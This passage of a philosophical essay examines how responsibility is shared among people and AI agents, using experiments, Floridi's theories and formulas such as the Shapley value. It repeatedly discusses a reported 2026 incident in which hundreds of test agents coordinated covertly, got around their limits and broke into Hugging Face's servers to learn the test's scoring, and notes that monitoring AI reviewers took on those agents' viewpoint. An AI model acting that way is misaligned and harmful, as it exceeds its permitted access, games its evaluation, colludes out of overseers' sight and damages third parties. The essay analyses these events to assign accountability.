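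A company that replaces an employee with a program may therefore lose somebody who would have refused. That risk doesn't depend on how the person giving the instructions feels. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so their study doesn't show that people cheated because they felt less responsible.

Delegation can also make people behave better. In a collective risk game, group members must contribute enough money to reach a shared target or risk losing what they have kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people who let programs play for them cooperated more. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), choosing a program in advance works as a commitment, because players can't change course in anger when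 others contribute too little. In the die task, by contrast, delegation let people lie without saying so. In both experiments, most participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves.

### Studies from 2026 of people working with AI

Newer studies use situations closer to office work, and their results conflict on whether AI makes people seem less responsible. In one of the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 602 people read about misconduct in processing bank loans. When the harm was serious, they rated a human employee about 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale if the employee's colleague was an AI instead of another person. The paper's explanation is that people think someone working with an AI has more autonomy.

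In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, medium or large part. As its part grew, the human's average responsibility score fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The fall in the human's score is compatible with the finding that an AI colleague may attract less blame than a human one. It is less informative, though, because the scenarios told readers how much authority the person had, so the ratings partly repeat that information.

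Both studies mainly concern judgements about people in stories. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), by contrast, 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent, which sent an email without asking them first. Most thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. The paper calls this mixture of satisfaction and discomfort "delegation regret". The result suggests that users notice a loss of control even when nothing has gone wrong, at least when the agent is new to them. They may stop noticing with repeated use.

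### Does intentional binding measure agency at all?

Critics of intentional binding argue that it has little to do with intentions. They hold that the interval between two events seems shorter whenever people believe that one caused the other, and that a voluntary keypress is just a clear case of a cause. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that recent experiments found comparable binding without any intended action, and that the earlier comparisons with involuntary movements were methodologically flawed. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* describes a mathematical model that infers only whether the action caused the tone, and that can produce both a shorter interval after a voluntary keypress and a longer one after a movement triggered by a magnetic pulse.

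Defenders reply that binding does not occur when a machine moves the participant's finger, and that it sometimes matches people's own judgements of control, as *Beyond the “urge to move”* points out. The first reply relies on the kind of evidence that critics dispute. The cockpit experiment supports the second, because each participant's estimates and ratings varied together very closely. But both depended on the same four autopilot settings, so anything else that changed with automation could have affected them too. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* finds that binding does not come from the brain's predictions about its own movements, but allows that binding could still strengthen the sense of agency by making an act and its effect seem closer together.

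The critics seem to have the better case about the mechanism, so a long estimate does not directly show that someone feels less responsible. But a purely causal account has to explain why executors under orders gave longer estimates, even though their keypress caused the tone in both conditions. Perhaps they thought of the commander as the real cause. If so, the experiment is still relevant to the problem of many hands, because people who obey orders would see a weaker link between their actions and the results. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the cockpit experiment in a similar way.

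The dispute does not affect the experiments with Cozmo, which used ratings, or the cheating experiments, which recorded what people did. The binding studies are also not fully independent of one another, because Patrick Haggard, who helped introduce the measure, co-authored both the cockpit study and the 2018 study of orders.

### From feeling less responsible to taking less care

A person can feel less responsible without being so, and Thompson's criteria do not include how the person felt. The developers who told Widder and Nafus that harm was somebody else's concern were probably sincere, but they may still have been wrong.

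The sense of agency matters mainly because people who don't think an outcome depends on them may stop checking it. The weaker brain signal in Beyer's game is some evidence for this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a survey in which office workers who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, but the survey was about trust in AI, not the sense of agency.

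Other results suggest that people's feelings and conduct are not simply linked. In the second experiment of the 2022 study of orders, commanders felt more responsible with a machine than with a person, yet they ordered the same number of shocks. In the 2018 study, the drop in a participant's sense of agency as commander did not predict how many more shocks she would order. These experiments give some reason to expect less care when people share a task, but no way to predict how careful a particular person will be.

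Apart from the cheating experiments and the surveys, these studies are mostly laboratory games with a few dozen participants at most, who stood to lose points or gain a few cents. Real operators have training and may lose their jobs over a mistake, which should make them more careful. They also work for months without anything going wrong, which probably makes them less careful. So the experiments can't explain why the OpenAI staff who saw warning signs did not stop the tests. Workload or a lack of authority could explain it equally well.

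These experiments bear on what a company can expect of its staff. An operator who approves an automated decision has her own duty to check it, but the company that gave her the task can foresee that her attention may slip. Before it counts her approval as a safeguard, the company could show her some wrong decisions and see how many she stops.

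## Whether artificial agents count among the hands

Whether an artificial agent belongs among the many hands depends on whether a "hand" is anything that contributed to the harm, or only something that is accountable for the harm or deserves blame for it. People who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for the result, but that does not mean the machine has taken over the responsibility.

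Programs clearly contribute to outcomes under the but-for test, which applies whether or not a cause has a mind. Without the mutual fund's sell program, the market would probably have fallen less on 6 May 2010, and without OpenAI's agents, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not have happened.

Accountability is harder to establish because, in Bovens's sense, it requires a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. Unlike a trading rule, an AI agent can answer questions, but a fresh copy of the same model remembers nothing of what an earlier copy did unless someone supplies the record. An agent that has stopped running can't face consequences.

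Blame requires a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes disagreement over whether moral responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can be morally responsible. Brey (2014) finds three features in most definitions of a moral agent: it can reason about right and wrong, others expect it to follow moral standards, and it is responsible for what it does. OpenAI's agents came close to having the first two. They described the attack as unethical in their recorded reasoning, and OpenAI expected them to keep to the rules of the test. It is unsettled whether such text amounts to moral judgement or only resembles it. The definition also can't be used to show that an agent is responsible, because it already includes responsibility as a condition.

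### Floridi and Sanders's three criteria

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define agency without asking whether machines have minds. Their definition depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing a system. A driver describes a car by its speed and steering, while a mechanic describes it by its fuel pressure. At a given level, a system is an agent if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

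Floridi and Sanders call an agent moral if its actions can do good or evil. They define good and evil by a threshold on the agent's observed features, which is easiest to apply when the features are numbers. For a learning program that sets radiation doses, the threshold might be the dose the doctor prescribed. The program is good if it never exceeds the threshold and evil if it ever does. They conclude that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. A program can therefore be accountable, as the source of a harmful action, without being responsible for it. This is a weaker sense of accountability than Bovens's, because the program does not have to explain its actions to anyone.

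| Criterion | Mutual fund's sell program, 2010 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Met: it sold more when volume rose | Met: they answered messages and used tools |
| Autonomy | Doubtful: it followed the previous minute's volume | Met: they worked for hours without new instructions |
| Adaptability | Not met: its speed changed but its rule did not | Depends on the level of description |

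In the 2026 transcripts, agents changed their methods after learning from one another. But a language model's weights normally don't change while it runs, so an engineer can also describe the same agent as a fixed rule that turns text into more text.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, bases an objection on this difference between the user's view and the designer's. It treats the rules that control an agent as a table and argues that if nothing can modify the table, the agent is not a moral agent, however it looks to a user, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This seems right for the sell program, whose rule somebody chose. It is less helpful for the agents of 2026, because their tables were produced by training, not written entry by entry. Their designers' responsibility therefore depends on how they trained and tested the model.

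The threshold also applies to each agent separately. On 6 May 2010, the trading programs could each have stayed within a sensible limit while their combined sales emptied the order book.

### Harm from actions that are harmless one by one

Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, argues that many morally neutral or negligible interactions can add up to a good or evil action. He compares this to knowledge that a group has but no member does. Suppose one person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has it, and another knows only that it is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but it follows from what they know together.

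In Floridi's account, most actions have no moral weight because their effects are too small or cancel each other out. The surroundings can also absorb a potentially bad action. A speeding driver may hurt nobody because other drivers are careful, but this stops working if too many people speed. Small good actions need to add up before they matter. One of his examples is a British bank whose credit cards gave Oxfam 25p for every £100 that customers spent. Together with a payment for each new account, these cards raised £3 million for the charity between 1994 and 2007.

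He therefore recommends policies that combine small good actions and break up potentially bad ones before they accumulate. The five-second pause in E-mini trading is a plausible example of breaking them up.

The Flash Crash fits the idea of distributed moral action well. Apart from Sarao's deception, the crash consisted of ordinary trades. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because breaking into another company's servers is wrong even when one agent does it alone. The idea is more useful for the days before the attack, when agents left notes in shared software and answered requests for help. Those actions were also breaches, though minor, because OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

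### Faultless responsibility on a small network

If no single action was wrong, it is unclear who should answer for the result. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, explains why nobody turns out to be responsible under theories that focus on intentions. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause harm, it does not follow that either of them meant to cause it. Floridi proposes starting from whoever suffers the harm and holding the whole network that produced it responsible, regardless of anyone's intentions.

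Floridi treats a group of people and programs like a neural network trained by back propagation. In this method, a training program measures the error in the network's output, traces it back through the connections and adjusts each one to reduce the error. For the method to work on a group, its members must be able to act on their own, interact, and change their behaviour in response to the outcome.

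Suppose five households on one street each have a program that starts charging their electric car at midnight, when electricity becomes cheap. Each charger draws 7 kilowatts, and the street's transformer has 30 kilowatts to spare. One night all five cars need charging. Together they draw 35 kilowatts, the transformer fails, and a neighbour's oxygen machine stops. Four cars would have drawn only 28 kilowatts, so each charger is a but-for cause of the failure, even though nobody did anything unusual.

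| Floridi's step | On this street |
|---|---|
| Identify the harm | The power cut that stopped the oxygen machine |
| Identify the network that caused it | The five programs, their owners, and the company that set the cheap rate |
| Make every member responsible | Each answers for the whole power cut |
| Correct the outcome | Two owners delay charging until one o'clock |
| Repeat until the outcome is acceptable | Every charger reduces its draw to 5 kilowatts |

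The first correction fails because each car takes four hours to charge, so by one o'clock all five are charging at once and drawing 35 kilowatts again. If each car draws only 5 kilowatts, the total is 25 kilowatts, which the transformer can supply, although each car then needs 5.6 hours to charge. A sixth household whose car was away that night can show that it was not involved, and Floridi would release it from responsibility.

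Each member is responsible for all of the harm, so adding members does not reduce anyone's responsibility. Adding the programs makes a difference only if they can change what they do. For example, a charger that measures the load on the street could reduce its own draw after a power cut. If only the owners can change the settings, holding the programs responsible adds nothing to holding the owners responsible.

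Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, so that members restrain themselves and one another before any harm occurs. He says the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish people for failing. But he also describes the members as morally answerable and open to praise or blame, which is hard to reconcile with the word "faultless". His proposal is easier to defend as forward-looking responsibility, meaning that everyone who helped cause the power cut now has a duty to help prevent the next one.

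### Objections to faultless responsibility

Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold someone responsible who did nothing wrong, and he calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks advance notice makes up for some of the unfairness. He also points out that we already blame presidents and chief executives for things they knew nothing about, and he considers it more precise to spread responsibility over everyone involved.

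His two legal examples come from the Netherlands, where cyclists may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948, the Dutch Supreme Court held each of three cyclists entirely responsible for riding abreast, because each could easily have corrected the violation. In a 1931 case about four ships moored side by side on a river where the limit was three, it had held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not easily have moved.

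These rulings support a narrower principle than Floridi's. All four ships were necessary for the violation, but the court excused three. It asked who could have corrected the situation, which is close to asking who was at fault. Floridi allows for this by suggesting that responsibility could vary with a member's ability to avoid the outcome. On the street, that would put most of the responsibility on the electricity company, which could stagger the start of its cheap rate.

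Floridi's rule faces a more serious difficulty in cases like the Flash Crash. If everyone who traded during a crash were fully responsible for it, a cautious firm would leave the market at the first sign of a fall. Prices fell so far in the Flash Crash partly because buyers disappeared, so in a market that depends on people continuing to buy, the rule could help cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Floridi acknowledges that the rule could make people too cautious or drive them out of the network, and suggests incentives such as insurance to keep them in. He also expects reckless members to rely on the restraint of careful ones.

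The agents of 2026 could not change their behaviour in response to anything once they had stopped running, so any correction had to come from OpenAI, which could retrain the model or keep its agents apart. But training can also teach a model the wrong lesson, as it had before the attack. Floridi admits that his mechanism is neutral about which outcomes are good and could even turn a good outcome into a bad one. Reuther and Schumann conclude in *Responsibility of Distributed Environments with Human, Artificial and Hybrid Agents* that people have to define the desired outcome before the network acts. OpenAI had rules for its tests, but the rewards did not always match them.

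### The case against counting machines

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, holds that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. They matter morally because people build purposes into them and use them in ways that affect others, but they have no intentions of their own. In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), Johnson and Miller reply to Floridi and Sanders that choosing a level of description does not settle whether a machine is a moral agent. They warn that some levels hide the people who are part of any computer system.

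Her view fits the trading programs, because a person chose the sell program's rule and the program carried it out. It is harder to apply to OpenAI's agents, because nobody at OpenAI intended an attack. But people can also be responsible for what they carelessly allow, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after seeing agents get around their limits.

An article on AIhub describes how, after a cascading failure, the phrase "autonomous behavior" can seem to explain what happened without identifying anyone responsible. The article traces every apparent decision by such a system to objectives, limits and permissions that people chose. That claim is too broad, since nobody at OpenAI chose to give the agents a message board. But somebody did choose to switch off the usual safeguards, and attributing the outcome to "autonomous behavior" would obscure that person's responsibility.

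Counting a machine among the hands doesn't have to reduce anyone else's responsibility. If two people lift a stone that neither could lift alone and drop it on someone, each can be fully to blame, and adding a robot to the group would not change what they did. Compensation is different because the total is fixed, so when one party pays more, the others pay less. People may treat blame as a fixed total too, as readers may have done in the 2026 study of a legal decision. If juries and the public think this way, Johnson's concern is reasonable even if philosophers reject that view of blame.

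### Sharing responsibility with a machine

People and machines might share responsibility unequally, as adults and children do. An adult can usually do more than a child, foresee more and intervene more often. Society also makes parents and teachers responsible for children. For both reasons, the adult bears the larger share.

When a person works with a machine, judging responsibility by ability can conflict with judging it by custom. The machine may react faster and process more data than the person, who often can't predict what it will do. Judged by ability, the machine would sometimes deserve the larger share of responsibility, but custom treats machines as tools and holds only people responsible. In a driving lesson, for example, the instructor bears more responsibility than the learner. If a driving system replaced the instructor and could intervene just as well, it would bear the larger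 share if judged by ability, but none if judged by custom.

This comparison applies only when the person and the machine both influence events as they happen. It doesn't cover a navigation app, whose advice the driver can ignore, or a system that a person merely starts. It is therefore of little use for the 2010 crash or the 2026 attack, because no person could have intervened trade by trade in the fastest part of the crash, and nobody at OpenAI was taking part in the attack. Even where the comparison fits, it's unclear what it would mean to punish a machine for its share.

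In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems with corporations, which also pursue goals and affect people without being human. We already hold corporations responsible, and List thinks AI systems could also be responsible under certain conditions. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) starts from the same comparison. Altehenger and a co-author object that List's account leaves out blame, which is central to how people hold one another responsible.

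A corporation can answer for its conduct because it has money, lasts for years, and has directors whom a court can question. The sell program and OpenAI's agents had none of these, although the companies that ran them had all three. The comparison therefore gives little reason to hold these programs responsible, but it suggests what a future AI system would need in order to answer for its conduct.

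Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?* describes a more modest proposal by Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Gianfranco Basti and Tobias Holstein. They include AI systems among those who share responsibility, along with designers, companies, regulators and users. But they hold an AI system responsible only for its assigned tasks, such as monitoring or checking decisions, and give it no moral or legal responsibility.

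Responsibility for tasks helps show where a system failed. The exchange's automatic safeguard in 2010 did its task when it halted trading. So did the monitoring tool that flagged unusual activity at OpenAI in June 2026. The failure there came afterwards, when staff decided the test could continue. An inquiry that simply blamed "the AI" would miss that decision.

The three researchers also want a second AI to check whether the first is behaving well before it acts. This check may be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators' AI reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may share its faults.

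### When many agents act as one

All these proposals consider machines individually, or as parts of a system that includes people. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the group may itself have been an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a way to test such claims. They treat a group as one agent if a model with a single goal-directed agent predicts what the group does. The predictions must also hold after somebody changes the conditions, so a plausible account of past behavior is not enough.

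Their simplest example is a common design for learning programs in which an "actor" chooses the action that a "critic" rates highest, and the critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself. But the researchers prove that, for a single decision, a model with one agent that maximises the reward gives the same results as the detailed model of both parts, so in this sense the pair has a goal that neither part has.

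They also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. Suppose each member follows the same strategy whatever the mechanisms in the rest of the system are, and the simplified model preserves every distinction in the information on which the group acts. The group is then not an agent in any useful sense. (The qualification is necessary because we can describe anything as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, but such a description predicts nothing.)

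In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues divided 1,000 citizens among five countries that voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels better than a forecast of no change.

| Voting rule | Error compared with the forecast of no change |
|---|---|
| Voters pay for the cost that their votes impose on others | 95% smaller |
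| The median preference wins | 89% smaller |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% larger |

The citizens had the same kinds of preferences under every voting rule, but a country behaved like an agent only when its rule combined those preferences consistently. Collective agency can therefore depend on how the members are connected, and it comes in degrees.

The trading programs of 2010 probably fail the test. The sell program followed the same rule regardless of how the other programs behaved, and the high-frequency firms traded in much the same pattern during the crash as before it. Attributing a goal to the whole market would not have helped anyone predict the crash. The learning programs that kept prices high in Calvano's experiments come closer to passing, because each adapted to the other until the pair behaved much like a single seller.

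OpenAI's agents are the strongest candidates for being treated as a single agent. Hundreds of them joined the attack mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and treating them as one agent with that goal explains what they did. But the single-agent explanation also has to predict what they would have done under other conditions. An experimenter could repeat the test in a sealed environment and tell the agents at the start exactly how the scoring worked. If the group shared that goal, it should then lose interest in breaking into other systems. If hundreds of agents carried on, each for its own reasons, the single-agent explanation would be wrong. The messages from July can't settle this, especially since the investigators warn that their account may exaggerate the coordination.

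If the group acted as one agent, the excuse that others would have attacked anyway would fail, because it applies only to individual members. But a group can be predictable when treated as one agent without being responsible for anything. This group also no longer existed when the questions began.

### What would change if machines counted

Investigators would have to examine the agents as well as the people, and keep the records that make this possible. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack examined the agents but largely left out the people. Counting agents among the hands is useful only if investigators examine the people just as closely.

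Counting artificial agents among the hands would not require the law to accept a new excuse. California bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, so a court there can already consider a program's part in causing the harm without excusing the company that used it.

Compensation would change most if programs could be held liable for a share of a harm. Suppose a harm costs the victim $100,000 and a court assigns 30% of it to a program. The program owns nothing, so the victim loses $30,000 unless the company that ran it has insured it or set money aside. If the law requires the company to do that, the company pays for the program's share whether or not any person was careless, much as it would under strict liability.

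## Calculating each participant's share of a joint outcome

A court that assigns 30% of a harm to one participant needs a method for calculating that figure. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and a simplified market crash is enough to compare them. Suppose three trading programs, each with a different owner, sell 60, 30 and 30 units on the same afternoon. The market crashes if total sales reach 80 units, so their combined sales of 120 cause a crash.

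### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Without program 1, the other two would have sold only 60 units and the market would not have crashed. If only program 2 or only program 3 had been absent, sales would have been 90 units and the market would still have crashed. By the but-for test, program 1 is therefore the only cause, although its 60 units could not have crashed the market alone.

If each program instead sells 50 units, any two of them sell 100, which is enough to cause the crash. Removing one program never prevents it, so none of the three counts as a cause. Like the clerks who could each have signed the permit, each owner can say that the harm would have happened anyway.

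In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) adopt a test that legal scholars developed for such cases. A contribution counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual contributions that was sufficient for the outcome. Programs 1 and 2 together sold 90 units, which was enough for a crash, but program 1's 60 units alone would not have been. Program 2 is therefore a cause, even though program 3's sales meant the crash would have happened without it. When each program sells 50, each is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient for a crash, so all three are causes. Braham and van Hees give the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough, so that under the but-for test none of them contributed to the rescue.

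The test still excludes contributions that make no difference. A fourth program that sold 5 units, for example, would be necessary only if some group of the others had sold between 75 and 79 units, and no group did.

Much of software consists of conditional rules, which complicates the test. Suppose another program has a rule to sell 80 units before the close unless the market has already crashed. The market crashes first, so the program sells nothing. But the rule guarantees a crash one way or another, so applying the test to the rule would count the program as a cause even though it did nothing. Braham and van Hees discuss the same problem with an assassin who will shoot a victim only if a second assassin has not already poisoned him. They apply the test to what people actually did. An investigator should therefore apply it to the record of trades and not to the programs' code, although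 the code may show that an owner was running a dangerous program.

### Voids and fragmented responsibility

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome when that person was a cause of it, could act autonomously, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. The alternative doesn't have to prevent the outcome. When each program sells 50 units, none of the owners could have stopped the crash alone, but each could have avoided contributing to it by not selling. If not selling was a reasonable alternative, all three are responsible.

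A responsibility void occurs when people cause an outcome together and none of them had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Suppose there are two identical markets. The owner of program 1 has to sell 60 units today and the owner of program 2 has to sell 30, but each can choose where. Neither knows the other's choice, and each thinks the other is equally likely to pick either market. They pick the same one, and it crashes. Both contributed, but the other market would have been just as risky, so neither is responsible for the fact that a crash occurred. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with two friends who arrange to meet, forget to agree on a place, and go to different ones.

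Voids can also result from mistaken beliefs. If each owner had good reason to be certain that nobody else was selling, a sale of 50 units would have seemed harmless, and nobody would be responsible for the crash. Braham and van Hees think these cases are rare in committees but admit that their reasons are less convincing elsewhere. Such voids should be rare among trading programs too, since owners who can't see one another's plans have no grounds for certainty, and uncertainty about what others will do is a much weaker excuse.

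Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a committee is choosing among Ben and Alice, who work in the same field, and Charlie, who works in another. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice helped create the tie and could have voted for Charlie, so that member is responsible for the appointment of someone in Ben's field but not for the appointment of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man but not of someone in Ben's field, and only the chair is responsible for both.

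Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person can dictate the outcome. The theorem shows only that some combination of choices and beliefs will produce one of these problems, not that either is common. It also assumes that someone should answer for a very wide range of features. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids. For a system of many companies' agents, the theorem suggests that we cannot expect one company to answer for every aspect of every outcome unless it controls every outcome.

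### The Shapley value

The sufficient-set test shows which programs contributed but not how much. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets in which each contribution is necessary. Program 1 is necessary in three sets: with program 2, with program 3, and with both. Programs 2 and 3 are each necessary in one. Dividing each count by their total, five, gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Voting theorists use the same calculation, the normalised Banzhaf index, to measure a voter's power.

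A more widely used method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. A participant's share is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join. In our example, we add the programs one at a time in each order and see which one takes sales to 80 or more.

| Order of joining | Total after each program joins | Program that triggers the crash |
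|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 60, 90, 120 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 60, 90, 120 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30, 90, 120 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30, 60, 120 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30, 90, 120 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 60, 120 | 1 |

Program 1 triggers the crash in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Programs 2 and 3 have 1/6 each. The general formula for participant i is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

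where n is the number of participants and the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The number of members in S is |S|, and v(S) is 1 if S would have caused the crash without the others and 0 if not. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For program 1, the groups that matter are program 2 alone (1/6), program 3 alone (1/6) and both together (1/3), which add up to 2/3.

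Shapley shares always add up to the whole, participants with identical contributions get equal shares, and a participant that never makes a difference gets nothing. If each of three programs sells 50 units, each has a share of 1/3.

These properties make the Shapley value attractive, but we can't determine from the facts of the crash whether to use it or the Banzhaf index. We could also divide responsibility by units sold, which gives program 1 a share of 1/2. If the crash cost $1.2 million, program 1's owner would pay $800,000 by the Shapley value, $720,000 by the Banzhaf index and $600,000 by units sold.

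### Shares when the outcome depends on chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases where the same actions can lead to different outcomes. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. Car 1 would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop if it had braked, and car 2 would have had a 60% chance.

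For each group of cars, v is now the probability of a collision if the cars in the group do what they actually did and all other cars act to make a collision as unlikely as possible.

| Cars that do not brake | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| Only car 1 | 60% |
| Only car 2 | 20% |
| Neither | 12% |

If car 1 joins first, it raises the chance of a collision from 12% to 60%. If it joins second, it raises the chance from 20% to 100%. These increases of 48 and 80 percentage points average 64, so car 1's share is 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a share of 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because the cars would have run that risk even if both had braked. If both cars brake and still collide, both shares are zero, which seems right for an unlucky accident.

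Car 1 gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. But the model begins at the junction, so it leaves out why anyone let car 2 drive on ice when it probably couldn't stop, which may be the most serious fault in the accident.

Mu and Najib also suggest that an agent could account for its likely share when choosing an action, by subtracting a penalty from its expected reward. Their worked example is unreliable because its formula gives a zero chance of collision when neither car brakes, whereas their earlier calculation gives 100%.

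### Being responsible for the lack of a responsible party

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter definition of responsibility than Braham and van Hees do. An agent is responsible for a harm only if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Responsibility gaps are common under this definition, and the paper studies a way to fill them that Shi introduced in 2024.

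Jiang and Naumov give an example in which factories A and B each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish in a river. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible when they die. In another version, B decides second and knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps its pollutant, B is responsible because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does. A could not have guaranteed their survival either, since B might have dumped, so again nobody is responsible. But if A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible.

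Clemency for death row prisoners has the same structure in many American states, where a board and then the governor must both support it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use this procedure to show that a fixed order of decisions does not always close a responsibility gap. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board can say that the governor might have refused anyway. By the reasoning in the factory example, the board would be second-order responsible, because its support would have left the governor to answer for the execution.

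The same idea applies to the three programs that sell 50 units each, if they sell in turn and each owner sees the earlier sales. After the first two have sold, the crash is certain. Neither of their owners could have guaranteed preventing it, because the other two programs might have sold 100 units between them. But if either had held back, someone would have been responsible for any crash that followed, so both are second-order responsible. The owner of program 3 is not responsible at any order, although the program's Shapley share is 1/3. The results differ because the Shapley value averages over every possible order, while Jiang and Naumov use the actual one.

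A proof shows that if n agents each act once, in order, and could have avoided the harm together, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. This closes every responsibility gap, but partly by definition. With three factories, factory A can be third-order responsible, meaning it is responsible for the fact that nobody was responsible for the fact that nobody was responsible for the harm. It is unclear what blame or compensation should follow from third-order responsibility. The result also requires each agent to know what the earlier ones did, which is unrealistic for programs that trade within the same second.

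Jiang and Naumov's other main result concerns checking in advance whether responsibility up to order d leaves any gaps in a system. They prove that this problem is "Π₂d₊₁-complete", which indicates how many layers the question has. For d = 1 there are three: for every harmful combination of actions, is there an agent with an alternative that prevents the harm for all later actions? Each further order adds two layers. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can answer such questions quickly in every case, and that more layers make them harder.

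A designer should not expect a tool that can quickly check any large system for gaps. Small systems are easy to check, and so are many large ones with a simple structure. The check is quick once someone has written out every possible combination of actions, but for 20 agents with two options each, that list has more than a million entries.

### How the model changes the shares

All these methods require a model of what would have happened if the participants had acted differently. In the example, we assumed that the crash needed 80 units and that a program that did not sell would have done nothing. The Shapley shares change considerably under other assumptions.

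| Assumption | Program 1 | Programs 2 and 3, each | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2/3 | 1/6 | – |
| The crash needs 95 units | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| A program that did not sell would have bought 15 units | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| The exchange could have halted trading, and we count it as a participant | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

After a real crash, nobody can rerun the afternoon's trading to see which assumption is true. Researchers still disagree about how much the mutual fund's sale contributed to the 2010 crash. Because they disagree about the model, no formula for shares can settle the question.

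Anyone building the model must also decide whom to include. Braham and van Hees mention a puzzle in which a man forgets to water his neighbour's plant and it dies. The Queen of England did not water it either, so by the sufficient-set test her omission is also a cause. We leave her out because nobody expected her to water it. Similarly, whether we count the exchange as a participant depends on whether we think it should have been ready to halt trading.

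An owner can reduce its share by splitting its sales among more programs. If the owner of program 1 replaces it with two programs that sell 30 units each, there are four identical programs, and any three are enough for a crash. Each has a share of 1/4, so the owner's share drops from 2/3 to 1/2 although it sells just as much. An investigator should therefore treat all the programs one company controls as a single participant.

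Each added participant doubles the number of groups to consider. Three programs form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and 30 form more than a billion. For the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the number of groups has 211 digits, and Mu and Najib's algorithm goes through them one by one. One can reduce the work by estimating Shapley shares from a random sample of orders, and by using the fact that interchangeable participants must have equal shares. But each sampled order still requires a prediction, which no calculation can supply, of what a smaller group of agents would have done.

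### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Suppose ten programs, instead of three, each sell 50 units. Each program's Shapley share falls from 1/3 to 1/10, although every owner did the same thing as before. *Graded Causation* (University of Bern) describes such shrinking shares as a problem if degrees of responsibility depend on degrees of causation. If blame were divided according to the shares, each owner would deserve less blame just because more programs took part.

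Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can explain talk of larger and smaller contributions through other things that clearly do come in degrees. In the example, it may be enough to say that program 1 sold twice as many units as program 2.

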